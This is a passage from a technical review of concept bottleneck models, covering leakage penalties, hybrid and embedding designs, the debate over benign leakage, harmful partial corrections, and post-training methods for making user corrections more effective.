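$$L=L_Y+\beta\sum_j L_{C_j}+\gamma\sum_j(\hat c_j-m_j)^2$$

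where γ sets the strength of the new penalty. It also settles what value a correction should use, which is simply −3 or 3 instead of a percentile of the training logits.

The penalty allows activations between these two values. If 80% of similar-looking images show a concept, the average squared distance is smallest at an activation of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. An activation can therefore still reflect uncertainty about the concept, and that uncertainty can carry information about the image.

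### Less leakage, and sometimes far less accuracy

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left out of the vocabulary some factors that affect the answer. MPI3D, for example, contains pictures of objects on a robotic arm, and the task is to name the object's shape. The researchers kept only images in which the named concepts and the arm's horizontal position together determine the shape, but did not name the position as a concept. They then measured how much the activations reduce the uncertainty about each omitted factor N, beyond what the true concepts reveal:

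$$\frac{H(N\mid C)-H(N\mid C,\hat C)}{H(N)}$$

Each cell in the table shows this leakage, averaged over the omitted factors, followed by task accuracy:

| Dataset | Plain CBM | Minimal CBM, low γ | Medium γ | High γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% / 99.9% | 10.7% / 92.7% | 6.7% / 46.0% | 0.0% / 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% / 100% | 2.5% / 100% | 0.2% / 32.2% | 0.0% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% / 73.8% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 17.6% / 70.5% |
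| CUB | 3.8% / 77.6% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 2.8% / 77.4% | 2.4% / 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% / 91.1% | 1.0% / 90.6% | 0.9% / 90.1% | 0.7% / 88.7% |

On the two synthetic datasets, a strong penalty removed all the leakage this test can detect. Accuracy fell to about the level of an autoregressive hard CBM (24.2% and 29.7%), which is presumably close to the most the named concepts allow. The lost accuracy had come from real information about the answer that those concepts did not cover.

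The row for Shapes3D also shows that the measure can miss leakage. With a low γ, measured leakage was only 2.5%, but the model still got every answer right, although the concepts alone support an accuracy of only about 30%. Its activations must have carried the answer itself. This can go undetected because the measure tests the omitted factors one at a time, and knowing an object's shape may not help much in predicting the colour of the floor or the wall.

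The penalty reduced leakage much less on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, leakage hardly changed, while accuracy fell by 3.3 points. On CUB, leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, which is not much more than the variation between training runs. These experiments also used weaker penalties, with γ between 0.05 and 0.5 instead of between 1 and 5. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult on varied images.

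Information irrelevant to the task was easier to remove. On Shapes3D, a plain CBM's activations reduced the uncertainty about an object's orientation by 20.6%, while the Minimal CBM's did not reduce it at all, even with the weakest penalty. Concept accuracy barely fell, from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB with the strongest penalty.

On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting many concepts could make a plain CBM less accurate, but it made Minimal CBMs more accurate. Minimal CBMs with a low or medium γ did best when users corrected only some of the concepts, and a high γ helped more when they corrected most of them. On AwA2, where little information had leaked into the concepts, corrections worked about equally well for all the models.

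Choosing γ is difficult because in practice nobody has labels for the omitted factors. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using the oracle impurity score (OIS), which needs only the activations and the concept labels. Its rank correlation with leakage was between 0.66 and 0.90, but these correlations were computed from fewer than ten models per dataset. Parisini and colleagues had found OIS too variable to separate most leaky models from cleaner ones, so it may be useful for comparing values of γ that are far apart but unreliable for values that are close.

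The penalty also treats every concept label as correct. The method removes information beyond the label, which is the same as information beyond the concept only when the label is right. A perfectly minimal activation would therefore reproduce the mistakes in CUB's species-level labels, or in those of a VLM that marks a boat wherever there is water.

### A penalty on everything the concepts know

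Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, place the penalty on the total information that the activations carry about the image. With Z for the network's internal representation of the image, they maximise

$$I(Z;\hat C)+I(\hat C;Y)-\beta\,I(X;\hat C)$$

In practice, the usual concept and task losses stand in for the positive terms. The penalty is less selective than that of Minimal CBMs. If the image determines the true concept, the total splits into two parts:

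$$I(X;\hat C)=I(C;\hat C)+I(X;\hat C\mid C)$$

The activation should contain I(C;Ĉ), and only the rest is excess. The penalty applies to both parts, so preserving the useful part depends on the concept loss.

The penalty can also be too weak to stop leakage when a concept is missing. In the OR example without an activation for c₂, the leaky activation for c₁ carries 0.5 bits more about the answer than the clean one and 0.5 bits more about the image. With β = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, leaking improves the task term by 0.5 bits and raises the penalty by only 0.25.

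One version of the method, IB_E, estimates the information during training. The extractor outputs a mean and a spread for each activation, and the model draws a random value ĉ from that range. The estimate compares how likely this value is for its own image with how likely it is for M other training images:

$$\hat I(X;\hat C)=\text{mean}\Big[\log p(\hat c\mid x)-\log\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(\hat c\mid x_m)\Big]$$

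If other images are just as likely to produce the same value, the difference is zero and the activation carries no information about its image. Each estimate uses 64 samples.

The other version, IB_B, replaces the estimate with an entropy-based bound, which the code computes from the predicted spreads. IB_B rewards noisier activations and weights the concept loss by 1 − β. At first this damaged the image encoder, and the model correctly identified only 60.8% of the birds in CUB. Accuracy rose to 72.6% once the researchers stopped the entropy term from changing the encoder.

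They added both versions to several existing designs. The table compares IB_E with the original models on CUB. A lower OIS means each learned concept carries less information about other concepts.

| Design | Species accuracy | OIS × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training | 70.8% → 72.6% | 4.69 → 2.00 |
| Hard, independent training | 64.4% → 69.1% | 3.77 → 3.69 |
| Autoregressive | 76.1% → 77.4% | 3.90 → 2.72 |
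| Probabilistic (predicts a distribution for each concept) | 71.8% → 73.4% | 4.30 → 2.57 |

On aPY, an image dataset with 32 everyday classes, the penalty raised the soft joint model's accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%. On AwA2, it made several models slightly less accurate, including the autoregressive one. Corrections helped the regularised soft model more than the original. Averaged over different numbers of corrected groups, its accuracy on CUB was 64.6%, compared with 54.4% for the original.

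It is less clear that the penalty caused these improvements. In the soft joint model, the activations carried *more* information about the image with the penalty than without it. Galliamov and colleagues argue that the plain model had compressed too much and lost useful features. If so, the improvement did not come from the compression that the method is supposed to produce. Changing β from 0.1 to 0.9 also made almost no difference, and species accuracy for IB_E stayed between 72.4% and 72.9%. The random noise in the activations, which the original models lack, could explain part of the gain.

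A theorem in the paper guarantees better generalisation if β is small enough. For CUB's 4,796 training images, the theorem requires a β of roughly 0.002 or less, so the guarantee does not cover β = 0.5.

The leakage results outside CUB also warrant caution. The original autoregressive and probabilistic models each have the same scores on AwA2 as on CUB, including the error margins, which suggests a copying mistake. With the full vocabulary, the OIS scores on aPY are all within 0.1 of those on AwA2, although the datasets are quite different.

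Like Minimal CBMs, the method needs concept labels and inherits their errors. It also leaves considerable leakage when the vocabulary is incomplete. Without the most informative half of CUB's concepts, IB_E lowered the soft joint model's OIS from 16.29 to 13.23, still far above the 4.69 of the plain model with all its concepts. Removing the remaining leakage could reduce accuracy. With only 22 of CUB's concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that an independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of the birds, compared with 73.3% for a model that could use information from outside the vocabulary.

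## Whether leakage must be removed when concepts are missing

Researchers disagree about how to respond to that 26-point gap. Some treat leakage as a fault to remove, even if the model loses accuracy. Others argue that a model with an incomplete set of concepts needs the extra information, and that researchers should instead keep it from interfering with corrections.

### Two designs that let extra information through

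A *hybrid CBM* has a side channel, a list z of unnamed activations that the prediction head receives alongside the concepts:

$$(\hat c, z) = g(x) \qquad\qquad \hat y = f(\hat c, z)$$

The concept labels train ĉ, but only the task loss trains z. When a user corrects a concept, z stays the same. Ideally, z will capture whatever the vocabulary lacks, so that the named activations leak less.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried this design on their task with a missing concept, but the named activations still leaked. Their extra activation predicted the missing concept with an average AUC of 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs. Training doesn't fix the sign of an unnamed activation, so an AUC near 0, which means the ranking is reversed, is as informative as one near 1. The extra activation may therefore have captured the missing concept more often than the average suggests.

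A *concept embedding model* (CEM) represents each concept by two vectors instead of one number. The network computes both from the image, one for the case that the concept is present and one for the case that it is absent. It then mixes them according to the predicted probability $p_i$:

$$v_i = p_i\,v_i^{+} + (1-p_i)\,v_i^{-}$$

Suppose that for the photograph of the Savannah sparrow, the two vectors for "striped chest" are (0.9, 0.4) and (−0.7, 0.4), and the model gives stripes a probability of 0.2. The head receives (−0.38, 0.4). If a user marks the stripes as present, the head receives (0.9, 0.4) instead. The second number is the same in both cases, so it can carry information unrelated to stripes, such as the shape of the bill, and the correction does not delete it. An ordinary CBM has only one number for stripes, which the correction would overwrite.

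CEM training usually includes random corrections so that the head learns to respond to them. In the version that Espinosa Zarlenga tested, each concept had a 25% chance of being set to its true value during training.

Parisini and colleagues found that CEMs leaked substantially with every setting they tried. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* prevents this by using the same vectors for every image, so the vectors cannot encode details of any individual image. But this may bring back the original problem, that predictions based on the concepts alone are less accurate.

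### What a user cannot see or safely correct

The biopsy example from Parisini and colleagues illustrates two objections to leakage. The model relies on signs that the cancer has spread without showing them to the pathologist, and correcting the tumour grade is unsafe because doing so also changes that hidden information.

A hybrid CBM could answer the second objection by keeping the information about spread in its side channel, where correcting the grade would not change it. The first objection remains, because the pathologist could check every named concept, find them all correct, and still not know why the model recommends a treatment.

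One way to find out how often this matters is to remove the side channel and see whether the answer changes. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) defines the *sidechannel independence score* as the share of images for which it does not:

$$\text{SIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb 1\big[\hat y_i \text{ with the side channel} = \hat y_i \text{ without it}\big]$$

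If the answer changes for 150 of 1,000 test images, the score is 0.85. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the score on new images of the same kind is within about 0.04 of this. But a high score does not show that the concepts are free of leakage, because removing the side channel does not remove information that has leaked into the named activations.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible with the true concepts, but makes an exception for side channels, which can legitimately exceed that limit. Espinosa Zarlenga counts a side channel as leakage, so a hybrid CBM with perfectly clean concepts leaks under that definition but not under the first.

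### The argument from incomplete vocabularies

Espinosa Zarlenga defended leakage in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The argument has four steps:

1. Real vocabularies are usually incomplete. Labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Automatic vocabularies do not solve this, since CBMs that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.
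2. If the true concepts C do not determine the answer Y, the image X contains relevant information that even perfect concepts lack. In symbols, I(Y; X | C) is greater than 0.
3. A model without leakage cannot use this information, however well it is trained.
4. User studies suggest that people do not want to give up accuracy for interpretability, so a practical model has to leak.

The third step is hard to dispute, but whether the fourth holds depends on how the model is used. A hospital might prefer a less accurate model whose reasoning a doctor can check completely, or it might pay for more labels.

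Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. For a hybrid CBM, they are

$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;Z\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

$$\text{localisation:}\quad I(Y;\hat C_i\mid Z,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

where $C_{-i}$ means all the concepts except the i-th. Sufficiency means that the side channel holds everything relevant that the concepts lack. Localisation means that what a concept contributes to the answer sits in its own activation, which is the part that a user can change.

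In the OR task with c₂ missing from the vocabulary, knowing c₁ leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the answer. A side channel that carries c₂ removes this uncertainty, so sufficiency holds. But even this ideal model fails localisation, because c₁ carries 0.5 bits about the answer once the side channel is known, compared with 0.311 bits on its own. Localisation is therefore only a rough guide when a named concept and a missing one interact.

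### Training on corrected concepts

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss that the model would have if a user corrected every concept. For a hybrid CBM, this is

$$L_{int}=\mathbb E\big[L_Y(f(c,z),\,y)\big]$$

With cross-entropy as the loss, the lowest value that the best possible head can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the answer:

$$H(Y\mid C,Z)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;Z\mid C)$$

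The data determine H(Y | C), so if the head is flexible enough to make the best use of its inputs, the only way to lower $L_{int}$ is to put more of the missing information into z. Minimising $L_{int}$ therefore maximises sufficiency.

There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it follows from neural networks' tendency to learn simpler solutions first. If the head uses the true concept values it receives, z has to carry only the remaining information, and storing the concepts there again would be extra work.

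The main experiment used the version of CUB with 22 concepts and a hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed activations. When trained in the usual way, this model hardly benefited from corrections, and neither did a CEM trained without random corrections. With $L_{int}$, both became more accurate as more concepts were corrected. The hybrid eventually became more accurate than an independently trained CBM with all 22 concepts correct. Its concept predictions were about as good as that CBM's, with an AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.939. The additional loss lengthened the training of a CEM by about 10%.

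These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. Two other results show the limits of the remedy. On a dataset of animals with only nine concepts, jointly trained CBMs without a side channel lost accuracy as concepts were corrected, even with $L_{int}$, because each correction overwrote leaked information. The method therefore needs to store this information where corrections do not overwrite it. On a dataset with 717 kinds of scene and about 20 images of each, a side channel could easily memorise the training images. Espinosa Zarlenga countered this by randomly switching off 75% of the side channel's activations during training.

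Another experiment used concept labels only in the corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons in an ordinary network and trained the network with $L_{int}$, overwriting those neurons with the true concept values. The network then responded well to corrections, and the neurons' own values predicted the concepts with an AUC of 0.81. This is evidence for localisation, but it also makes a good response to corrections weak evidence of accurate concepts. These neurons would give a user much poorer explanations than a CBM with an AUC of 0.94.

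### Is a leaky model less interpretable?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that claims about lost interpretability are hard to test because few people who make them define interpretability. One possible test is whether a leaky model gives the concepts similar weights to those in a clean model. For each bird species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the head of the hybrid CBM with those of the independent CBM. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two independent CBMs from different training runs shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without $L_{int}$ shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM.

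The comparison shows that the hybrid uses its most important concepts sensibly, but not that these concepts explain most of its answers. The 500 unnamed activations can together outweigh five large weights even if each contributes little. The 26-point gap between the two models' accuracies suggests that they often do, because it means that only the hybrid was right on at least a quarter of the photographs, and the named concepts alone are unlikely to explain those answers.

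Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a clean model with the same incomplete set of concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. This reply conflates explaining why a bird belongs to a species with explaining why the model predicted that species. A clean model's concepts may not explain why the bird belongs to the species, but they account completely for the model's prediction, whereas a hybrid CBM's concepts do neither.

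The position paper leaves safety aside. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaky models may learn misleading cues and may respond worse to corrections when the images differ from the training data, but regards misleading cues as a problem of neural networks in general.

### Leakage about the answer and leakage between concepts

An earlier paper, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), argues that well-controlled task leakage can be useful when the concept vocabulary is incomplete, but that leakage between concepts is "always undesirable".

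The asymmetry makes sense when users correct concepts. If the activation for "striped chest" also encodes whether the eyebrow is warm-coloured, a user who corrects the eyebrow leaves the old value in the activation for stripes, where the head can still use it. This copy is unnecessary because the eyebrow already has its own activation. A missing concept has no activation of its own, so the model can only encode information about it in the activations for other concepts.

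However, which form leakage takes depends on which concepts are in the vocabulary. In the OR task, the leaky activation for c₁ reveals c₂. This is leakage between concepts if c₂ is in the vocabulary, and the potentially useful form otherwise.

### A true correction that makes the answer worse

In October 2026, researchers from both sides of the dispute published *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). They include Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, the last-named author of the paper by Parisini and colleagues. The group proves that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for benign leakage and still become worse when a user corrects a concept.

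The proof builds an example, which the biopsy can illustrate. Let c be 1 if the tumour is high-grade and u be 1 if the cancer has spread, and suppose that both are as likely as a coin toss and independent. The model has to predict how urgent treatment is, on a made-up scale where

$$y = c + 3u$$

Only the grade is in the vocabulary, and the extractor gets it wrong in 1% of cases. The side channel carries the information about spread, but in a form that depends on the *predicted* grade:

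$$z = \hat c \oplus u$$

The symbol ⊕ is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The head can undo this step because ĉ ⊕ z equals u, so it outputs ĉ + 3(ĉ ⊕ z). It recovers spread even when the predicted grade is wrong, because it decodes z with the same wrong grade that the network used to encode it.

Now a pathologist notices a wrong grade and corrects it, while z stays the same. The table lists every case in which the prediction was wrong:

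| True grade c | Spread u | True urgency | Predicted grade ĉ | z | Answer before | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The correction increases the error in the answer from 1 to 3, because the head now combines the true grade with a side channel encoded for the wrong grade, and so gets the spread wrong. The average squared error over all patients rises from 0.01 to 0.09.

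Yet the model meets the conditions for benign leakage. Localisation holds exactly, with one bit on each side. For sufficiency, the side channel should carry one bit about the answer beyond what the true grade provides, and it carries 0.92 bits.

The theorem generalises this. For any error rate p below one half and any n above 0, there is a model of this kind whose concept prediction is wrong with probability p, for which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by only

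$$h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

and for which correcting the concept raises the expected squared error by at least np. The shortfall can be as small as one likes and the harm as large as one likes.

The harm grows without limit only because the scale of the answers does. To increase n, the proof replaces the 3 in the example with √(n+1), which spreads the possible answers further apart. Relative to the variance of the answers, the harm is always less than 4p, so it shrinks as the concept predictions improve. But the answer still gets worse every time the pathologist corrects a real mistake, which is the case that matters to a user, and that damage does not shrink.

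The theorem also concerns the two conditions, not $L_{int}$. Training with $L_{int}$ would discourage this model, because a side channel that stored u would give perfect answers after correction. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the conditions alone cannot guarantee useful corrections, because the usefulness of a correction also depends on the head.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

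$L_{int}$ covers only the case where every concept is correct, but a user given a hundred concepts will usually check only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish *endpoint harm*, the increase in average loss after all corrections, from *partial harm*, the increase after only some of them.

Partial harm can occur without leakage. A clean model for the OR task with both concepts in its vocabulary might predict only c₂ for an image where only c₁ is present. Its answer is still right because the two mistakes cancel. If a user corrects c₂ alone, both concepts are marked absent and the answer becomes wrong. Correcting c₁ as well makes it right again.

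A side channel adds more ways for this to happen, because the head may have learned to rely on certain combinations of z and predicted concepts, including incorrect predictions. Each correction can create a combination that never occurred in training.

Verghese and colleagues add a loss that penalises single harmful corrections. Let S be the set of concepts already corrected, i the next one, and $\ell_S$ the task loss for an image with the concepts in S corrected. The loss is

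$$L_{mono}=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S)\big]$$

If the task loss goes from 0.5 to 0.8 with one correction and to 0.4 with the next, the penalties are 0.3 and 0. $L_{int}$ would include only the final 0.4. There are too many sets to try all of them, so each training step draws five at random, from the first correction to the last. The penalty can change the side channel and the head but not the concept predictions, so the model cannot avoid the penalty by distorting its concepts.

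The researchers first tested the two losses on synthetic data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 unnamed ones, where they could try all 120 orders of correcting the named concepts. Without either loss, 84% of the orders made the model worse at some point than it was before any correction. This happened more often when the answer depended more on the unnamed concepts. $L_{int}$ removed the endpoint harm but not the partial harm. Adding $L_{mono}$ cut the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%, but $L_{mono}$ alone was less effective against endpoint harm.

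### The results on birds

For CUB, Verghese and colleagues chose 80 different sets of 50 concepts, which left varying amounts of information about the species unexplained. For each set, they trained three hybrid CBMs with 32 unnamed activations on CLIP's embeddings, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Harm is the change in average cross-entropy on the test photographs.

| Training | Species accuracy | Endpoint harm | Worst partial harm | Harmful paths |
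|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual losses | 77.9% | 0.0198 | – | – |
| With $L_{int}$ | 78.2% | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| With $L_{int}$ and $L_{mono}$ | 78.1% | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Under the earlier objective, nine out of ten paths included a harmful point, although correcting everything did no harm. The new loss reduced this to about half, with almost no drop in accuracy. As in the synthetic data, harm was greater for vocabularies that left more unexplained. The concept predictions got slightly worse. Their mean squared error was 0.141 with the usual losses, 0.156 with $L_{int}$ and 0.146 with both.

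The percentages make the problem look larger than it is, because a path counts as harmful if the average loss ever rises by more than 0.00000001. The worst partial harm under $L_{int}$ was 0.0054, which means the probability of the right species fell by about half a per cent on average, though it may have fallen much more for individual photographs.

The benefit of corrections was even smaller. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the probability of the right species by about 0.2% on average (an endpoint harm of −0.0019). These models evidently got most of their information from the side channel. A head that did not use the named concepts would have no harmful paths, so a low rate of harm is reassuring only if corrections also help.

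Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid had gained much more from corrections, perhaps partly because that experiment used CUB's species-level labels, which make corrections unusually informative. Verghese and colleagues used the original labels for each photograph. These are closer to what a user would see but noisier, so some of the "corrections" must have replaced a right value with a wrong one.

Verghese and colleagues also corrected concepts in random order, whereas a user would probably start with those that look wrong or matter most. They acknowledge this limitation. They tested only hybrid CBMs, so it is unclear whether CEMs behave the same way.

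The joint paper narrows the dispute about corrections. Leakage does not have to make them useless, but a model that does well when every concept is corrected can still get worse when a user corrects only a few. The paper does not address the objection that leakage hides from users some of what a prediction depends on. A pathologist could correct the tumour grade more safely in a model trained with both losses, but would still not find out that its recommendation depended on signs of spread.

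## Repairing concepts after training

Those losses have to be part of training, but users can still improve a finished CBM by making each correction more effective or by removing a concept the model should not rely on.

### Letting one correction change related concepts

In an ordinary CBM, a correction changes only the concept that the user corrects. If a user marks a bird's main colour as yellow, a yellow crown becomes more likely, but the model keeps its old estimate for "yellow crown" until the user corrects that too.

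Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a small network v to make such follow-up changes. Its input is the list of activations c̃, in which the user's values have replaced the model's, and its output is a new value for every concept. The user's own values then go back in, so the network cannot overwrite them:

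$$u_i=\begin{cases}v_i(\tilde c)&\text{if the user has not corrected concept } i\\ \tilde c_i&\text{if the user has}\end{cases}$$

To train v, the researchers freeze a trained CBM and simulate users who correct one concept after another. After each correction, they compare u with the true concept values using cross-entropy. Training v requires no labels beyond those used to train the CBM.

Suppose a CBM gives a yellow warbler a probability of 0.27 for "yellow primary colour" and 0.38 for "yellow crown", and a user changes the 0.27 to 1. If 83% of the training photographs with similar values show a yellow crown, the network learns to output about 0.83 for the crown. The prediction head then receives 1 and 0.83 instead of 1 and 0.38.

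The updated values also affect which concept the user should check next. The system asks about the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5, so it is now less likely to ask about the crown. The number of corrections needed fell much more when the system chose concepts by their updated values than when it used the original ones. The table gives approximate numbers of corrections for sequentially trained CBMs. On CUB, one correction sets a whole group of concepts.

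| Dataset | Target | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 93.9% of species right | 24 | 16 |
| CUB | Concept loss cut to a tenth | 23 | 11 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 98% of classes right | 19 | 12 |
| AwA2 | Concept loss cut to a tenth | over 60 | 16 |

The largest saving, over 70%, is for concept loss on AwA2. Reaching a given accuracy on the answer took about a third fewer corrections.

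Both datasets suit the method because all images of a class have the same concept labels, so a few corrections nearly determine the remaining labels. Realignment helped much less on CelebA, where each photograph has its own labels. It lowered the total concept loss over a sequence of corrections from 1.59 to 1.52 on CelebA and from 6.71 to 3.15 on CUB. However, the CelebA experiment used only eight concepts, which left little to infer.

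Once a user has corrected a concept value, realignment makes the other values more accurate. It doesn't improve the concept extractor, which will make the same mistakes on the next photograph. The realignment network also adapts to the order in which the simulated users made their corrections during training, and it helped less when the order in testing was different.

### Modelling how concepts vary together

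Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the relations between concepts into the extractor. For each image, it predicts a mean logit μ for every concept and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the logits vary together. The head receives zeros and ones drawn from this distribution. When a user fixes the logit of concept 1 at η₁′, the standard formulas for a normal distribution update concept 2:

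$$\bar\mu_2=\mu_2+\frac{\Sigma_{21}}{\Sigma_{11}}(\eta_1'-\mu_1)\qquad\qquad \bar\Sigma_{22}=\Sigma_{22}-\frac{\Sigma_{21}^2}{\Sigma_{11}}$$

For the warbler, probabilities of 0.27 and 0.38 correspond to logits of −1 and −0.5. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. The method moves a corrected logit to the edge of a 99% confidence region, which for a single concept is 2.58 standard deviations away. The main colour's logit therefore rises from −1 to 1.58. The crown's mean logit becomes −0.5 + 0.8 × 2.58 = 1.56, a probability of about 83%, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.36. With a covariance of 0, the crown's logit would have stayed at −0.5.

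The confidence region avoids a problem with the usual practice of setting a corrected logit to the 95th percentile of the training logits. If the model already outputs a logit of 3 for "yellow" and the 95th percentile is 2, confirming that the bird is yellow would lower that logit to 2 and also lower the crown's logit.

On CUB and two other datasets, correcting concepts raised accuracy faster in Vandenhirtz and colleagues' model than in a hard CBM, a concept embedding model or the autoregressive CBM, especially over the first few corrections. The autoregressive model caught up or did better once users had corrected nearly all the concepts, but it took 15 times as long to make predictions. Vandenhirtz and colleagues show the effect of corrections as curves and do not count how many corrections their model saves.

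This method does change the learned concepts, because the extractor learns the covariance during training. The improvement before any correction is small. On CUB, concept accuracy rose from 95.0% for a hard CBM to 95.2%, and calibration error fell from 2.4% to 1.9%. On CIFAR-10, calibration error fell from 4.9% to 2.2%, but the concept labels came from CLIP, so the model may only have become better at predicting CLIP's labels.

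A covariance or a realignment network can also learn accidental correlations. An accurate correction to one concept may then shift the prediction for a related concept in the wrong direction. This is another possible cause of the harm from partial corrections that Verghese and colleagues describe.

### Newer ways to pass corrections on

A stochastic CBM normally has to be trained from scratch. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead freeze a finished CBM and train only a small module that supplies the covariance. On CUB, this took 12 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 16 minutes for a full stochastic CBM. The next table shows species accuracy before any correction, and the average over every possible number of corrections:

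| Model | Before corrections | Average over corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard CBM | 67.4% | 95.5% |
| Stochastic CBM | 65.5% | 96.7% |
| Added module | 68.4% | 96.8% |
| Added module, trained with simulated corrections | 68.2% | 97.0% |

The averages are close partly because every model does very well once most concepts are correct. Over the first few corrections, the full stochastic CBM still did better than the module trained without simulated corrections. Training the module with simulated corrections took almost four hours. Concept accuracy stayed at 94.9% with the module, so its benefit comes from how the model uses corrections. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which could matter in a hospital where a regulator has approved the original model. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only on CUB.

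In the tumour example from the previous section, correcting the grade did harm because the side channel stayed the same. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) puts the side channel's unnamed activations into the same normal distribution as the concepts, so a correction can update them too. Training also uses $L_{int}$, the loss when every concept is correct. With only 22 of CUB's concepts or nine of AwA2's, the model recovered accuracy that a stochastic CBM loses, and corrections still worked. Users still cannot interpret the unnamed activations, which have to be related to the concepts without merely copying them.

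*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) passes corrections down a hierarchy of concepts. In one example, the model misclassified a locker room as a server room. When a user corrected "electrical equipment", the model also corrected the narrower concepts "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment", and it gave the right answer only after these further corrections. Correcting "circuit breaker" makes sense because a circuit breaker cannot be present if there is no electrical equipment. But technical equipment need not be electrical, so an error in the hierarchy can spread a correction to concepts it should not affect.

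### Reusing past corrections

All these corrections apply to a single image. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, add a memory, so that a correction made after training can help with later images:

1. When a user corrects an image, store the corrected values together with the image's embedding, taken just before the extractor's last layer.
2. For a new image, find the nearest stored embedding.
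3. If it is closer than a threshold, apply the stored correction. Otherwise, leave the prediction alone.

The threshold is as large as possible without making the model less accurate on images whose answers are known. If the threshold is 1, a user's correction to one sparrow also applies to a sparrow at a distance of 0.6, but not to one at 1.4.

The researchers compared this with *fine-tuning*, which continues training the CBM on the corrected images. In both digit tasks, the concepts are the digits and the model has to say whether a digit is odd or even. The table shows accuracy on the answers:

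| Test | Original CBM | With memory | Fine-tuned CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted copies of corrected bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, with few 9s in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits, with misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7% on the bird photographs to which the system applied a stored correction. The smaller overall gain implies that the system applied corrections to only about one photograph in twenty. The test was also easy because each new image was a blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered copy of one that a simulated user had already corrected. In a harder test, a model trained on handwritten digits was applied to photographs of house numbers, and corrections to some of these photographs raised accuracy on others from 51.0% to 57.3%.

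The memory can also flag images that resemble earlier mistakes for a person to check. On ordinary CUB photographs, this was hardly better than flagging images with low-confidence answers (an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.84). It helped more when the training photographs had contained misleading coloured patches (0.85 compared with 0.77).

The memory leaves the extractor and the head unchanged, so it covers up the extractor's errors without removing them. Fine-tuning, which changes the extractor, did better in two of the three tests. The advantage of a memory is that people can inspect it. A wrong correction will spread to similar images, but someone can find and delete it.

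### Deleting a concept from the head

Some faults affect a whole class of images. Suppose every training photograph of a table also shows a dog, and the model has learned to treat "dog" as a sign of a table. Correcting "dog" in one photograph doesn't help with the next. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore *prune* the concept in their Post-hoc CBM by setting its weight for "table" to 0.

Pruning alone lowers the scores for tables compared with other classes, so they also scale up the remaining positive weights. If P is the set of pruned weights and R the set of remaining ones, each remaining weight becomes

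$$\tilde w_i = w_i\left(1+\frac{\sum_{j\in P}|w_j|}{\sum_{j\in R}|w_j|}\right)$$

If the weights are 3 for "dog", 2 for "legs" and 1 for "wood", pruning "dog" doubles the other two weights to 4 and 2, so the total stays at 6.

In ten tests of this kind, pruning raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and pruning with rescaling raised it to 75.0%. Fine-tuning reached 85.9%, but it requires images without the misleading object, whereas pruning requires no data.

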